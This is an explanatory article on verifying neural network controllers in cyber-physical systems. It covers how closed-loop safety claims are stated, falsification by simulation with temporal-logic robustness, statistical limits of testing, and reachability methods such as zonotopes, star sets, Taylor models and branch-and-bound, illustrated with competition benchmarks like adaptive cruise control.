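# Closed-loop verification of neural network controllers in cyber-physical systems

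## Stating the safety claim for a neural network in a control loop

Closed-loop verification is the attempt to prove or refute that a physical system controlled by a neural network stays safe from every starting state its designers allow. In these cyber-physical systems, software commands a machine, the machine moves, sensors measure the movement, and the software issues its next command. Examples include cars that keep their distance from the car in front, drones, docking spacecraft and insulin pumps. The subject takes its equations of motion from control theory. It also draws on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct for all inputs instead of testing them on only some.

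A safety proof needs an exact claim. With a neural network in the loop, that claim has more parts than one might expect, and leaving one out can change the verification result.

### The loop

Engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state, x, is the list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and angles, that determines its future motion under a given command. The equations of motion give the rate at which the state changes, dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the command. The controller network is a function N that maps the measured state to a command.

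*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) defines a neural network as a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), replacing negative numbers with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, which computes ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), or z. The first hidden neuron is active when z is positive and the second when z is negative. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network computes a linear formula, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

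The network runs on a computer, at intervals. The interval is the control period, δ. At time kδ the sensors measure the state, the network computes uₖ = N(x(kδ)), and the actuators hold that command while the plant goes on moving:

dx/dt = f(x(t), uₖ) for kδ ≤ t < (k+1)δ.

This arrangement, called sample-and-hold, is part of the safety claim. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network must bring a pendulum's angle to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does so with a control period of 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, cannot model sample-and-hold, so it let the network react continuously and found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches that range too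 late. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

### Why a sensible answer from the network is not enough

An open-loop property is a statement about one input and one output of the network, without the plant. The standard examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues proved several for a prototype, including that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) quote another, that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They point out that such properties do not make the system safe, since safety also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the network commands next.

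A network can satisfy the property at every step and still let the aircraft pass too close, as a calculation with Bak and Tran's turn rates shows. Suppose two aircraft fly head-on, each at 800 feet per second, and are 10,000 feet apart. The network chooses a command every second, and a strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second. If it alternates between strong left and strong right turns, every output is a turn, so the property holds each time. But each right turn cancels the heading change from the left turn before it, so the aircraft has moved only about 130 feet sideways when the two meet, well inside the 500 feet that Bak and Tran count as a near mid-air collision. A steady left turn would have moved it about 800 feet. If that turn began when the aircraft were 5,000 feet apart, it would move it only about 200 feet, which is again too close.

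Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, distinguish specifications for a neural network alone, which concern its outputs, from specifications for a closed-loop control system, which concern the states of the plant.

### What a complete claim contains

The formal definition in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) includes the equations of motion, the controller, the time step, the number of steps, the initial set (all starting states for which the claim is made), the set of disturbances, the goal states, the unsafe states, and the operating domain (the region in which the designers expect the system to remain). Regulators use a similar but looser concept, the operational design domain, which is the conditions in which a system is meant to operate.

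Disturbances are whatever the designer does not control, such as wind, modelling error or a human pilot, and they can determine whether the system is safe. In another competition benchmark, VerticalCAS, the network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply. For an aircraft with an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, three tools proved the encounter safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. Two of them, CORA and CROWN-Reach, also analysed a pilot who always picks the worst acceleration and found a violation.

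Sensing is easy to overlook because it is so often idealised. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) models the network's input as a measurement y = h(x), some function of the state, but many studies set y = x, which assumes perfect sensors. Bak and Tran make this assumption openly. They also assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed and that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They argue that a system should at least be safe under such favourable conditions. This reasoning works well when the aim is to find failures, but a proof of safety under the same assumptions is less valuable.

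The adaptive cruise control benchmark from the 2026 competition is small enough to state in full. A car follows another at a set speed, the car in front brakes, and the question is whether the follower keeps a safe distance. In the table, p is a car's position, v its speed, a its acceleration and c the acceleration its controller commands. The benchmark doesn't give units of length, but metres fit.

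| Part of the claim | Adaptive cruise control benchmark |
|---|---|
| Plant equations | For each car: dp/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v² (the last term is air drag) |
| Controller network | Five layers of 20 neurons. Inputs: set speed (30), desired time gap (1.4 s), own speed, distance to the lead car, relative speed. Output: c for the following car |
| Control period | 0.1 s |
| Initial set | Lead car: position 90 to 110, speed 32 to 32.2. Following car: position 10 to 11, speed 30 to 30.2. Both accelerations zero |
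| Disturbances | None; the lead car brakes with c = −2 throughout |
| Horizon | 5 s, or 50 runs of the network |
| Unsafe set | Every state in which the distance is less than 10 + 1.4 × the following car's speed |
| Sensing | Exact |

All four tools proved this claim, with immrax again using continuous feedback. The cars start at least 79 apart, and the rule requires about 52 at that point. Over the 5 s horizon, braking reduces the distance the lead car travels by about 21. By hand calculation, a following car that merely held its speed at 30.2 would still have a gap of about 67 at the end of the horizon and would pass, although it would break the rule at about 6.6 s. The proof excludes a network that accelerates into the car in front, but it does not show that the network brakes properly, which a reader who saw only the word "verified" would probably assume it does.

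### Avoid, reach and stability

The safety claim for cruise control is an avoid claim, meaning that no run from the initial set enters the unsafe set at any time up to the horizon. It can be written as a formula in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that vary over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as □[0,5] (D − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0), where D is the distance, v is the following car's speed, and the box means "at all times in the interval".

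A reach claim requires every run to arrive in a goal set before the horizon ends. In one competition benchmark, a small vehicle must drive into a box around the origin within 10 s, starting from any state in a tiny box about ten units away. In the definition by Akinwande and colleagues, different starting states may reach the goal at different times, but each starting state needs a single time step at which the goal set contains every state that the disturbances could have produced. Many tasks require both reaching and avoiding. For example, a robot in the same competition has to avoid an obstacle for 6 s and be in its goal region at the end.

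A stability claim asserts, with no time limit, that the system settles at an equilibrium, such as a pendulum standing upright, and stays near it. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Let g(x) be the state one control period after x. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the equilibrium is asymptotically stable if V(g(x)) < V(x) for every other state x in a region around it. Runs that start close enough then stay close and converge to the equilibrium, so checking a single step from each state in the region is enough to prove a claim about unlimited time.

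An avoid claim can also be proved without a finite horizon by finding an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. If the invariant contains the whole initial set and no unsafe state, the system is safe at all times. Invariants are hard to find, and most tools verify safety only over a finite horizon. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that this is often acceptable because some failures occur early if they occur at all, and some models are valid only for a limited time.

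The survey covers hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete switches. One example is an insulin pump that switches between dose levels while blood glucose changes continuously. A sampled neural controller is another example because its command jumps at every control period.

### Three possible verdicts

The reachable set at time t contains every state that the closed loop can occupy at t, starting from anywhere in the initial set. If the exact set can't be computed, a tool can compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The simplest kind is a box, which Li and colleagues compute by bounding each coordinate of the next state between a lowest and a highest value. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set, and the avoid claim holds. If the larger set does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive,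 because the system may never reach them.

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates the specification. Over-approximation is sound but, by itself, incomplete. For networks in isolation, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe how verifiers recover completeness by splitting the problem into smaller pieces with tighter bounds, until each piece yields a proof or one yields a counterexample. This takes exponential time in the worst case, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

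Tools report one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the over-approximation met the specification. "Falsified" means the tool found a counterexample. Some tools also check that the counterexample is not a result of numerical error in the simulation. CORA, for example, simulates random runs and, if one breaks the specification, recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds. "Unknown" means the tool has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

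An "unknown" result means that the tool's attempt did not settle whether the system is safe. On a double pendulum benchmark in the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown" after about 6 s. CROWN-Reach verified the claim in 67 s after splitting the same initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach verified it in 14 minutes using 72 pieces. Simulations that find no violation do not justify changing "unknown" to "verified". Chen and Sankaranarayanan report systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

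### Why "unknown" will not go away

Better engineering can make the third verdict rarer, but computational complexity limits how much. Katz and colleagues showed that, even for a ReLU network alone, without the plant, deciding whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given bad region is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known algorithm for finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time on some networks. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

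The loop makes verification harder, because no algorithm can settle every closed-loop claim that has no time horizon. Schilling and Zimmermann showed this using a single starting state and a plant that only copies the command into the state. They built a network with three inputs and three outputs that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a minimal kind of computer. Running the loop runs the program, so the loop reaches a target state if and only if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

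Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied how the difficulty grows with the horizon for ReLU networks only four neurons wide whose output becomes their next input. The problem is NP-complete if one measures effort against the number of steps, and NEXP-complete if one measures it against the number of digits needed to write that number down. NEXP provably contains harder problems than NP. With no bound on the steps, the problem is undecidable. They conclude that the difficulty of certification grows with the number of steps, not the width of the network, and that only restricting the dynamics or the network's parameters can avoid this.

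These are worst-case results, proved with networks built to imitate computers. Controllers are trained for other purposes, and the competition tools solve many of the benchmarks in seconds.

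## Searching for failures by simulation

Engineers usually look for an unsafe run before they try to verify a system, because a false safety claim can't be proved. One unsafe run is enough to disprove the claim, and simulating a run takes far less work than bounding all runs at once. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition on neural controllers, CORA attempts a proof only if its random simulations find no violation, and CROWN-Reach also has a component that samples runs to look for violations.

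Simulation also requires less knowledge of the system than a proof, which needs the plant's equations and the network's weights. A simulator can run compiled code that the tester cannot read. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use "falsification" to mean the search for any run that breaks the specification. Testers who want to find the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure also need a model of how likely each disturbance is.

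### From a requirement to a number

Falsification starts with a requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, which *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes as well established in industry. The logic's basic statements compare a function of the state with zero. "And", "or" and "not" combine these statements, and the operators "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" specify when they must hold. For example, Corso and colleagues write the absence of a near mid-air collision as □¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100), where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft in feet.

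The next step is to replace true and false with a number called robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run breaks it. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) defines the robustness of a basic statement as the value of its function. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. It follows that "or" takes the larger, "always" takes the lowest value over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.

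The cruise control requirement was □[0,5] (D − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0), where D is the gap and v the following car's speed. In the worst starting corner, the lead car is at 90 m and the following car is at 11 m, moving at 30.2 m/s. The gap is 79 m and the required distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m, so the robustness at time zero is 26.72 m. The "always" operator takes the lowest robustness over the run, so the run's robustness can be at most 26.72 m. If the following car held its speed, the robustness would be about 15 m over 5 s and about −4 m, a violation, over 7 s.

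An optimiser then looks for the run with the lowest score. In this benchmark the lead car always brakes the same way, so the optimiser can vary only the starting positions and speeds. It picks a starting state, simulates 5 s of driving, computes the score and uses it to choose the next starting state. It stops when a score falls below zero or the budget runs out. Testing only the corner of the starting set that looks worst would not be enough, because the network's commands also depend on the starting state, and a car that starts with more room may end up with less. The verification tools proved that this benchmark has no violation, so a falsifier would use its whole budget without finding one, which would not prove that none exists.

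Many systems also have inputs that change during the run, such as wind or throttle. A falsifier reduces each input to a short list of numbers, for example one throttle setting for every five seconds, and searches over possible values for those numbers.

Breach and S-TaLiRo are two long-standing tools that follow this approach. According to *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019), Breach takes requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, and S-TaLiRo takes them in Metric Temporal Logic, a close relative. *Evaluating Model Checking Approaches to Verify Stability of Control Systems in Simulink* (2015) lists S-TaLiRo's search methods, which include simulated annealing (a random walk that accepts fewer steps in the wrong direction over time), genetic algorithms and plain random sampling.

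Robustness can be a poor guide when a requirement mixes quantities of different sizes. One requirement for an automatic gearbox is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 s, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 s. To violate it, a run must keep the engine below 3,000 for the full 30 s and still reach a speed of 35 in the first 4 s. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,200 and the speed at 34. The engine condition fails by 200 and the speed limit holds by 1, so the robustness is the larger number, 200. Until the engine speed comes down, the optimiser gets no information about whether the car is going faster or slower.

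### What the tools find

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the falsification branch of the yearly competition. Eight tools took part, each with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers reran many of the reported violations to check them. Random sampling was the baseline. The table gives some of the results for inputs that change only at fixed times, with the average number of simulations in the successful trials.

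| Requirement | Random sampling | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | GLLMPro 10 of 10, after 1 simulation; ForeSee 8 of 10, after 473; Ψ-TaLiRo 5 of 10, after 1,132 |
| Five cars in a line: the last two regularly spend 5 s at least 8 apart | 0 of 10 | CRLFal 8 of 10, after 44; ForeSee 8 of 10, after 523 |
| Five cars in a line: a nested condition linking the gaps at the two ends | 10 of 10, after 37 | CRLFal 10 of 10, after 5; GLLMPro 7 of 10, after 251 |
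| Magnet with a neural controller: it settles again soon after leaving its target (looser tolerance) | 4 of 10, after 358 | GLLMPro 10 of 10, after 170; ForeSee 5 of 10, after 809 |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller: pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s | 0 of 10 | No tool found a violation |

Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. ForeSee builds on Breach and uses a search designed to avoid the problem of mixed scales. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent by trial and error to choose the inputs. GLLMPro sends the requirement, the signal names and the scores so far to GPT-5, a 2025 language model, and asks it for new inputs. GPT-5's first guess broke the gearbox speed limit in every trial, probably because its training covered what a throttle does. GLLMPro did worse than random sampling on the nested condition for the five cars, and Khandait and colleagues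 do not name a best tool.

Nobody knows whether the steam condenser is safe or the tools failed to find a fault. Part-X, an algorithm within Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to reduce this uncertainty by estimating the fraction of possible inputs that violate a requirement. Its 95% upper bound for the condenser was 0.0027%. These bounds need some caution, because on another requirement for the five cars, Part-X found violations in all ten trials and still gave an upper bound of zero.

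### Failures that are likely enough to matter

A falsifier may return a failure that no engineer would act on, such as a crash that no controller could prevent because an oncoming car swerved into the test car's lane at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the most likely path to a failure. Their method rewards a run that ends in failure and penalises one that doesn't, in proportion to how far it was from failing. It also adds the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance, so improbable behaviour lowers the total.

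They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, a collision avoidance system for airliners that is related to the ACAS Xu system for unmanned aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled code that hid its internal state, so the search instead chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The seed determined how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

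It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. The three-aircraft cases exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate, which is by agreeing in pairs on which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

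These percentages are not failure rates, since the search steered towards collisions and started from encounters likely to produce them. Other researchers had simulated a later prototype in about 6 million random encounters, of which 0.017% ended in a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS Xa side by side with TCAS, the system it was to replace, looking for cases in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting situations for each kind of case, and found 28 runs in which only ACAS Xa failed and 39 in which only TCAS did.

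### Writing down a traffic situation

For road vehicles, deciding what to simulate is a large part of the work. Scenario languages let an engineer describe a kind of situation and leave the details open, and some road safety standards now call for scenario-based testing. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, samples or searches these scenes, runs the simulator and computes the robustness.

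In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) extended this approach from simulation to a real car. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped, and walked on. Three parameters in the program could vary: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they stopped. The requirement was that the centres of the car and pedestrian stay more than 2.5 m apart.

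Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke the requirement. The team then repeated seven of the tests on a track, making 23 runs with a Lincoln saloon that ran the open-source driving software Apollo and a dummy on a motorised platform. In the two tests that had failed in simulation, 5 of 8 runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy after the software had failed to detect it for at least a second. In the five tests that had passed, 14 of 15 runs were safe. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, although the simulator had predicted 5.85 m. Simulation was thus a good way to choose track tests, since setting up the track took about eight people half a day, but it did not reliably predict individual runs.

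*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) presents a method for automatically turning scenario descriptions written in OpenSCENARIO DSL into tests. Engineers can use this language to state what should happen without scripting every movement. The method uses answer set programming to find combinations that satisfy a list of logical constraints, plans the vehicles' motion, and monitors the resulting runs.

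The search is far larger when the system uses a camera. Dreossi and colleagues consider an emergency braking system in which a neural network looks for obstacles in images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible images, too many to search directly. They therefore first simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. The classifier's answer decides the outcome in situations where the car is safe with the first and unsafe with the second. They search only those situations for images that the real network gets wrong, then feed each error back into the full simulation to see whether it causes a violation. They applied the method to two widely used image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3.

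Engineers can fix the faults that such searches expose, or retrain the network on them. If a search finds no faults, they still have to judge how much confidence that result justifies.

### How much failure-free testing is enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. A thousand such trials therefore support an upper bound of about 3 failures per thousand. For catastrophic failures of airliner systems, regulators look for a rate of about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

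The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the same calculation for cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and the calculation assumes that nobody changes the software during that time.

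The rule also assumes that the simulations resemble real use. Random sampling of the gearbox found no violation of the speed limit in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. By the 3/n rule, at most about 1 in 5,000 random inputs breaks the limit, but GLLMPro found a violation on its first attempt every time. Random inputs rarely hold the throttle down and stay off the brake, but drivers do this. The rule does not apply to a search that chooses its inputs adaptively, because its simulations are neither independent nor typical.

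Importance sampling is the main way to address the mileage problem. The tester simulates dangerous situations much more often than they occur, then corrects for this by weighting the failures. If a run x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, a failure in that run counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, if a certain kind of crash happens once in a million drives and the test produces it once in ten, each simulated crash counts as 1/100,000. The weighted average then gives an estimate of about one in a million after a few hundred simulated drives instead of many millions.

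In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around a test car to create safety-critical situations. The networks controlling those drivers learned only from such moments, because most driving contains nothing to learn from (Michigan Engineering, 2023). The team then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic. They found that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

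The US National Science Foundation, in *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, calls the resulting tests unbiased. This is correct only if p(x) describes real traffic, because any error in p(x) carries over into the estimate. For example, some of the sudden aircraft manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues found are rarer in practice than their model implied, because real pilots receive a traffic warning that the simulator left out. Feng and colleagues focused on moving objects and the shape of the road and left factors such as weather for later work, so their estimate would miss a crash that happens only in heavy rain, however many miles they simulated.

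## Computing every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis computes an over-approximation of the reachable set for each control period, starting from the whole initial set at once, whereas a simulation follows one run from a single starting state.

### The basic algorithm

Most tools for sampled controllers repeat the same steps, beginning with X₀, the initial set:

1. Bound the network's commands over the current set Xₖ.
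2. Push Xₖ and those commands through the plant's equations for one control period. This gives Xₖ₊₁, which contains every possible state at the end of the period. For a plant that moves continuously, the tool also computes a set covering the states in between.
3. Check whether these sets overlap the unsafe set. If they do, report "unknown", or split Xₖ and try again on the pieces.
4. Otherwise continue from Xₖ₊₁ until the horizon.

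The method is sound by induction, because if Xₖ contains every reachable state, so does Xₖ₊₁. But any unreachable states in Xₖ are also used to compute Xₖ₊₁, so a small overestimate can grow quickly.

For example, a plant with one state variable x might follow x′ = 1.2x + u, where x′ is the state one control period later and u is the control input. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. A network with two neurons computes u = −0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.8 ReLU(−x), which equals −0.8x, so the closed loop is x′ = 0.4x. If the state starts in [−1, 1], it lies in [−0.4, 0.4] after one step.

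Suppose a tool bounds the commands and the plant separately. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so u lies in [−0.8, 0.8]. The term 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2], and adding the two ranges gives [−2, 2]. The upper end requires x = 1 and u = 0.8, but the network outputs u = 0.8 only at x = −1. The tool loses this correlation between state and command because it bounds u on its own. Everett, Habibi and colleagues make the same criticism in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) of earlier methods that applied both extreme commands at every state.

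A zonotope relaxation keeps part of the correlation. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so one can write it as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁, where e₁ is an unknown number in [−1, 1]. Likewise, ReLU(−x) is −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂. Substituting both into the plant gives

x′ = 0.4x − 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₂,

which lies in [−0.8, 0.8]. The coefficient 0.4 is now correct. The remaining error comes from treating e₁ and e₂ as independent of x and of each other.

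| Method | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | ±2 | ±1024 |
| Zonotope relaxation, boxed again at each step | ±0.8 | about ±0.107 |
| True reachable set | ±0.4 | about ±0.0001 |

The zonotope bound ends up about a thousand times too wide, but it would still prove that the state never leaves [−1, 1]. The interval bound could not prove that even for the first step.

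Splitting the initial set at zero removes the error. On [0, 1] the first neuron is active and the second is not, so the network is exactly −0.8x and the next state lies in [0, 0.4]. On [−1, 0] the next state lies in [−0.4, 0], and the union of the two intervals is the true set. This works only if the tool tracks how u depends on x. If it bounds x and u separately, the same split still gives [−1.2, 1.2], and ten equal pieces give [−0.56, 0.56]. Finer pieces reduce the error further, but for a plant with six state variables, even ten pieces per coordinate make a million boxes.

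### What each representation keeps track of

**Intervals and mixed monotonicity.** Mixed monotonicity is a cheap way to push a box through a function f. One finds a function d(x, y) that increases with x, decreases with y, and equals f(x) when y = x. For every x in a box with lowest corner l and highest corner h,

d(l, h) ≤ f(x) ≤ d(h, l),

so two evaluations bound the whole box. The tool immrax uses this method together with linear bounds on the network. Its precision depends on when one combines plant and network. In the example, d(x, y) = 1.2x − 0.8y gives ±2 again, but simplifying the loop to 0.4x first gives d(x, y) = 0.4x and the exact answer.

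Boxes also fit badly around sets that rotate. If a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. If that box then rotates by 45 degrees and is enclosed in a new upright box, the width grows by the same factor again. After eight such turns the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the square would be back where it began. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

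A zonotope is the set of points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, where c is the centre, the vectors gᵢ are called generators, and each αᵢ ranges over [−1, 1]. Coordinates that share an αᵢ vary together, so the zonotope preserves linear correlations between them. Rotating a zonotope adds no error. Each relaxed neuron adds a generator, so tools must occasionally merge generators, which enlarges the set.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the plant and the network. These also allow products and powers of the αᵢ, so they can represent curved sets such as the parabola (α, α²). According to *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), polynomial equations map one polynomial zonotope exactly to another. Functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, need a polynomial approximation plus an error bound.

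**Star sets.** A star set, used by the tool NNV, has the same form as a zonotope, but arbitrary linear constraints Pα ≤ q replace the limits of ±1. The constraints allow exact treatment of a ReLU neuron: the tool cuts the star where the neuron's input is zero and continues with two stars. Since every neuron that can be either active or inactive may double the number of stars, NNV also has an approximate mode. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the output y then only has to satisfy

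y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

These constraints describe a triangle. In the small example they give exactly ±0.4 without any splitting, though with larger networks the triangles usually leave some error.

**Taylor models.** A Taylor model is a polynomial p plus an interval I. For every starting state x₀, the state at time t lies in p(x₀, t) + I. This form preserves how each later state depends on the starting state. It also covers the time between samples, so it suits smooth plants in continuous time. Among the tools that use Taylor models, Verisig turns a sigmoid network into a hybrid system, using the fact that the sigmoid σ solves the differential equation dσ/dz = σ(1 − σ). POLAR carries polynomials through the network's layers, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. In the example, approximating each ReLU by the best quadratic instead of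 a straight line reduces the bound from ±0.8 to ±0.5.

A Taylor polynomial is accurate near one point, but a reachable set may extend far from it. Xie and Alanwar proved that for functions such as the sigmoid, raising the degree increases the error once the interval exceeds a certain width. On [−4, 4], a degree-10 Taylor polynomial for the sigmoid is off by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid ranges only between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, is off by 0.00044. In one closed loop with a rational damping term, the Taylor version could no longer bound the reachable set at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version finished. On most of their test systems the gain was much smaller, with the Chebyshev version handling initial sets at most 22% wider. The choice makes no difference for polynomial plants.

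**Linear bound propagation.** This method bounds the network's output between two linear functions of its input. For a ReLU neuron with input between l < 0 and h > 0, Li and colleagues use

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the network's input remains. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, and graphics processors can do it for many sets at once.

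Every choice of α is sound, so the tool can search for the best one. In the small example, setting α to 0 for both neurons gives bounds of ±1.2, 0.5 gives ±0.8, and 1 gives the exact ±0.4. CROWN-Reach bounds the network in this way and passes the result to Flow*, a Taylor-model tool that analyzes the plant. Because the bounds on the command are functions of the state, the analysis preserves the command's dependence on the state.

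### Exact encodings of the network

Another family of methods turns one or more steps of the loop into an optimisation problem. A mixed-integer linear program has linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU neuron exactly with a variable s that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hs, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. To find the next box, the solver minimises and maximises each coordinate of the next state. In the example, it finds ±0.4.

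The plant's nonlinear functions still need to be approximated. OVERT encloses them between piecewise linear bounds. OvertPoly evaluates upper and lower bounds on a grid of points and connects them with flat pieces. This method also works for functions of several variables that do not separate easily.

Both tools can analyse one step at a time or encode several steps in one program. The one-step analysis, called concrete, encloses the result in a box after each step, which loses the correlations between coordinates and between steps. The multi-step analysis, called symbolic, keeps these correlations, but each extra step adds another copy of the network with its own 0–1 variables, and in the worst case the solver has to try exponentially many combinations of their values.

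Hybrid zonotopes encode the same choices in the set by restricting some coefficients to −1 or 1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses them to compute exact reachable sets when both plant and controller are recurrent ReLU networks, which carry a memory from step to step. If the user limits the number of two-valued coefficients, the method treats the neurons with the largest relaxation triangles exactly and relaxes the others. The triangle's area is h|l|/2 for a neuron whose input ranges from l to h, so a neuron with inputs from −1 to 1 takes priority over one with inputs from −0.1 to 1.

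### Branch-and-bound on the whole loop: CLIPPER

Splitting the initial set often makes up for looser bounds. Everett and colleagues used a linear relaxation that was less precise than an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, but fast enough to run on many pieces of the set. Combined with splitting, it reduced the overestimate of the reachable states by four-fifths compared with the earlier method, in 1/150 of the computing time.

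Branch-and-bound does this splitting systematically, and verifiers already use it on networks in isolation. They discard each region whose bound proves the claim and split the others in two. A simple rule is to split the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and split the side with the largest product.

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this procedure to the plant and network together. It connects all the steps up to the horizon into one graph. At each step, the current state feeds both the network and the plant's nonlinear functions, and a linear operation combines their outputs with any disturbance to give the next state. CLIPPER can then propagate linear bounds backwards through the whole graph, which preserves the correlations between state and command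 and across time steps.

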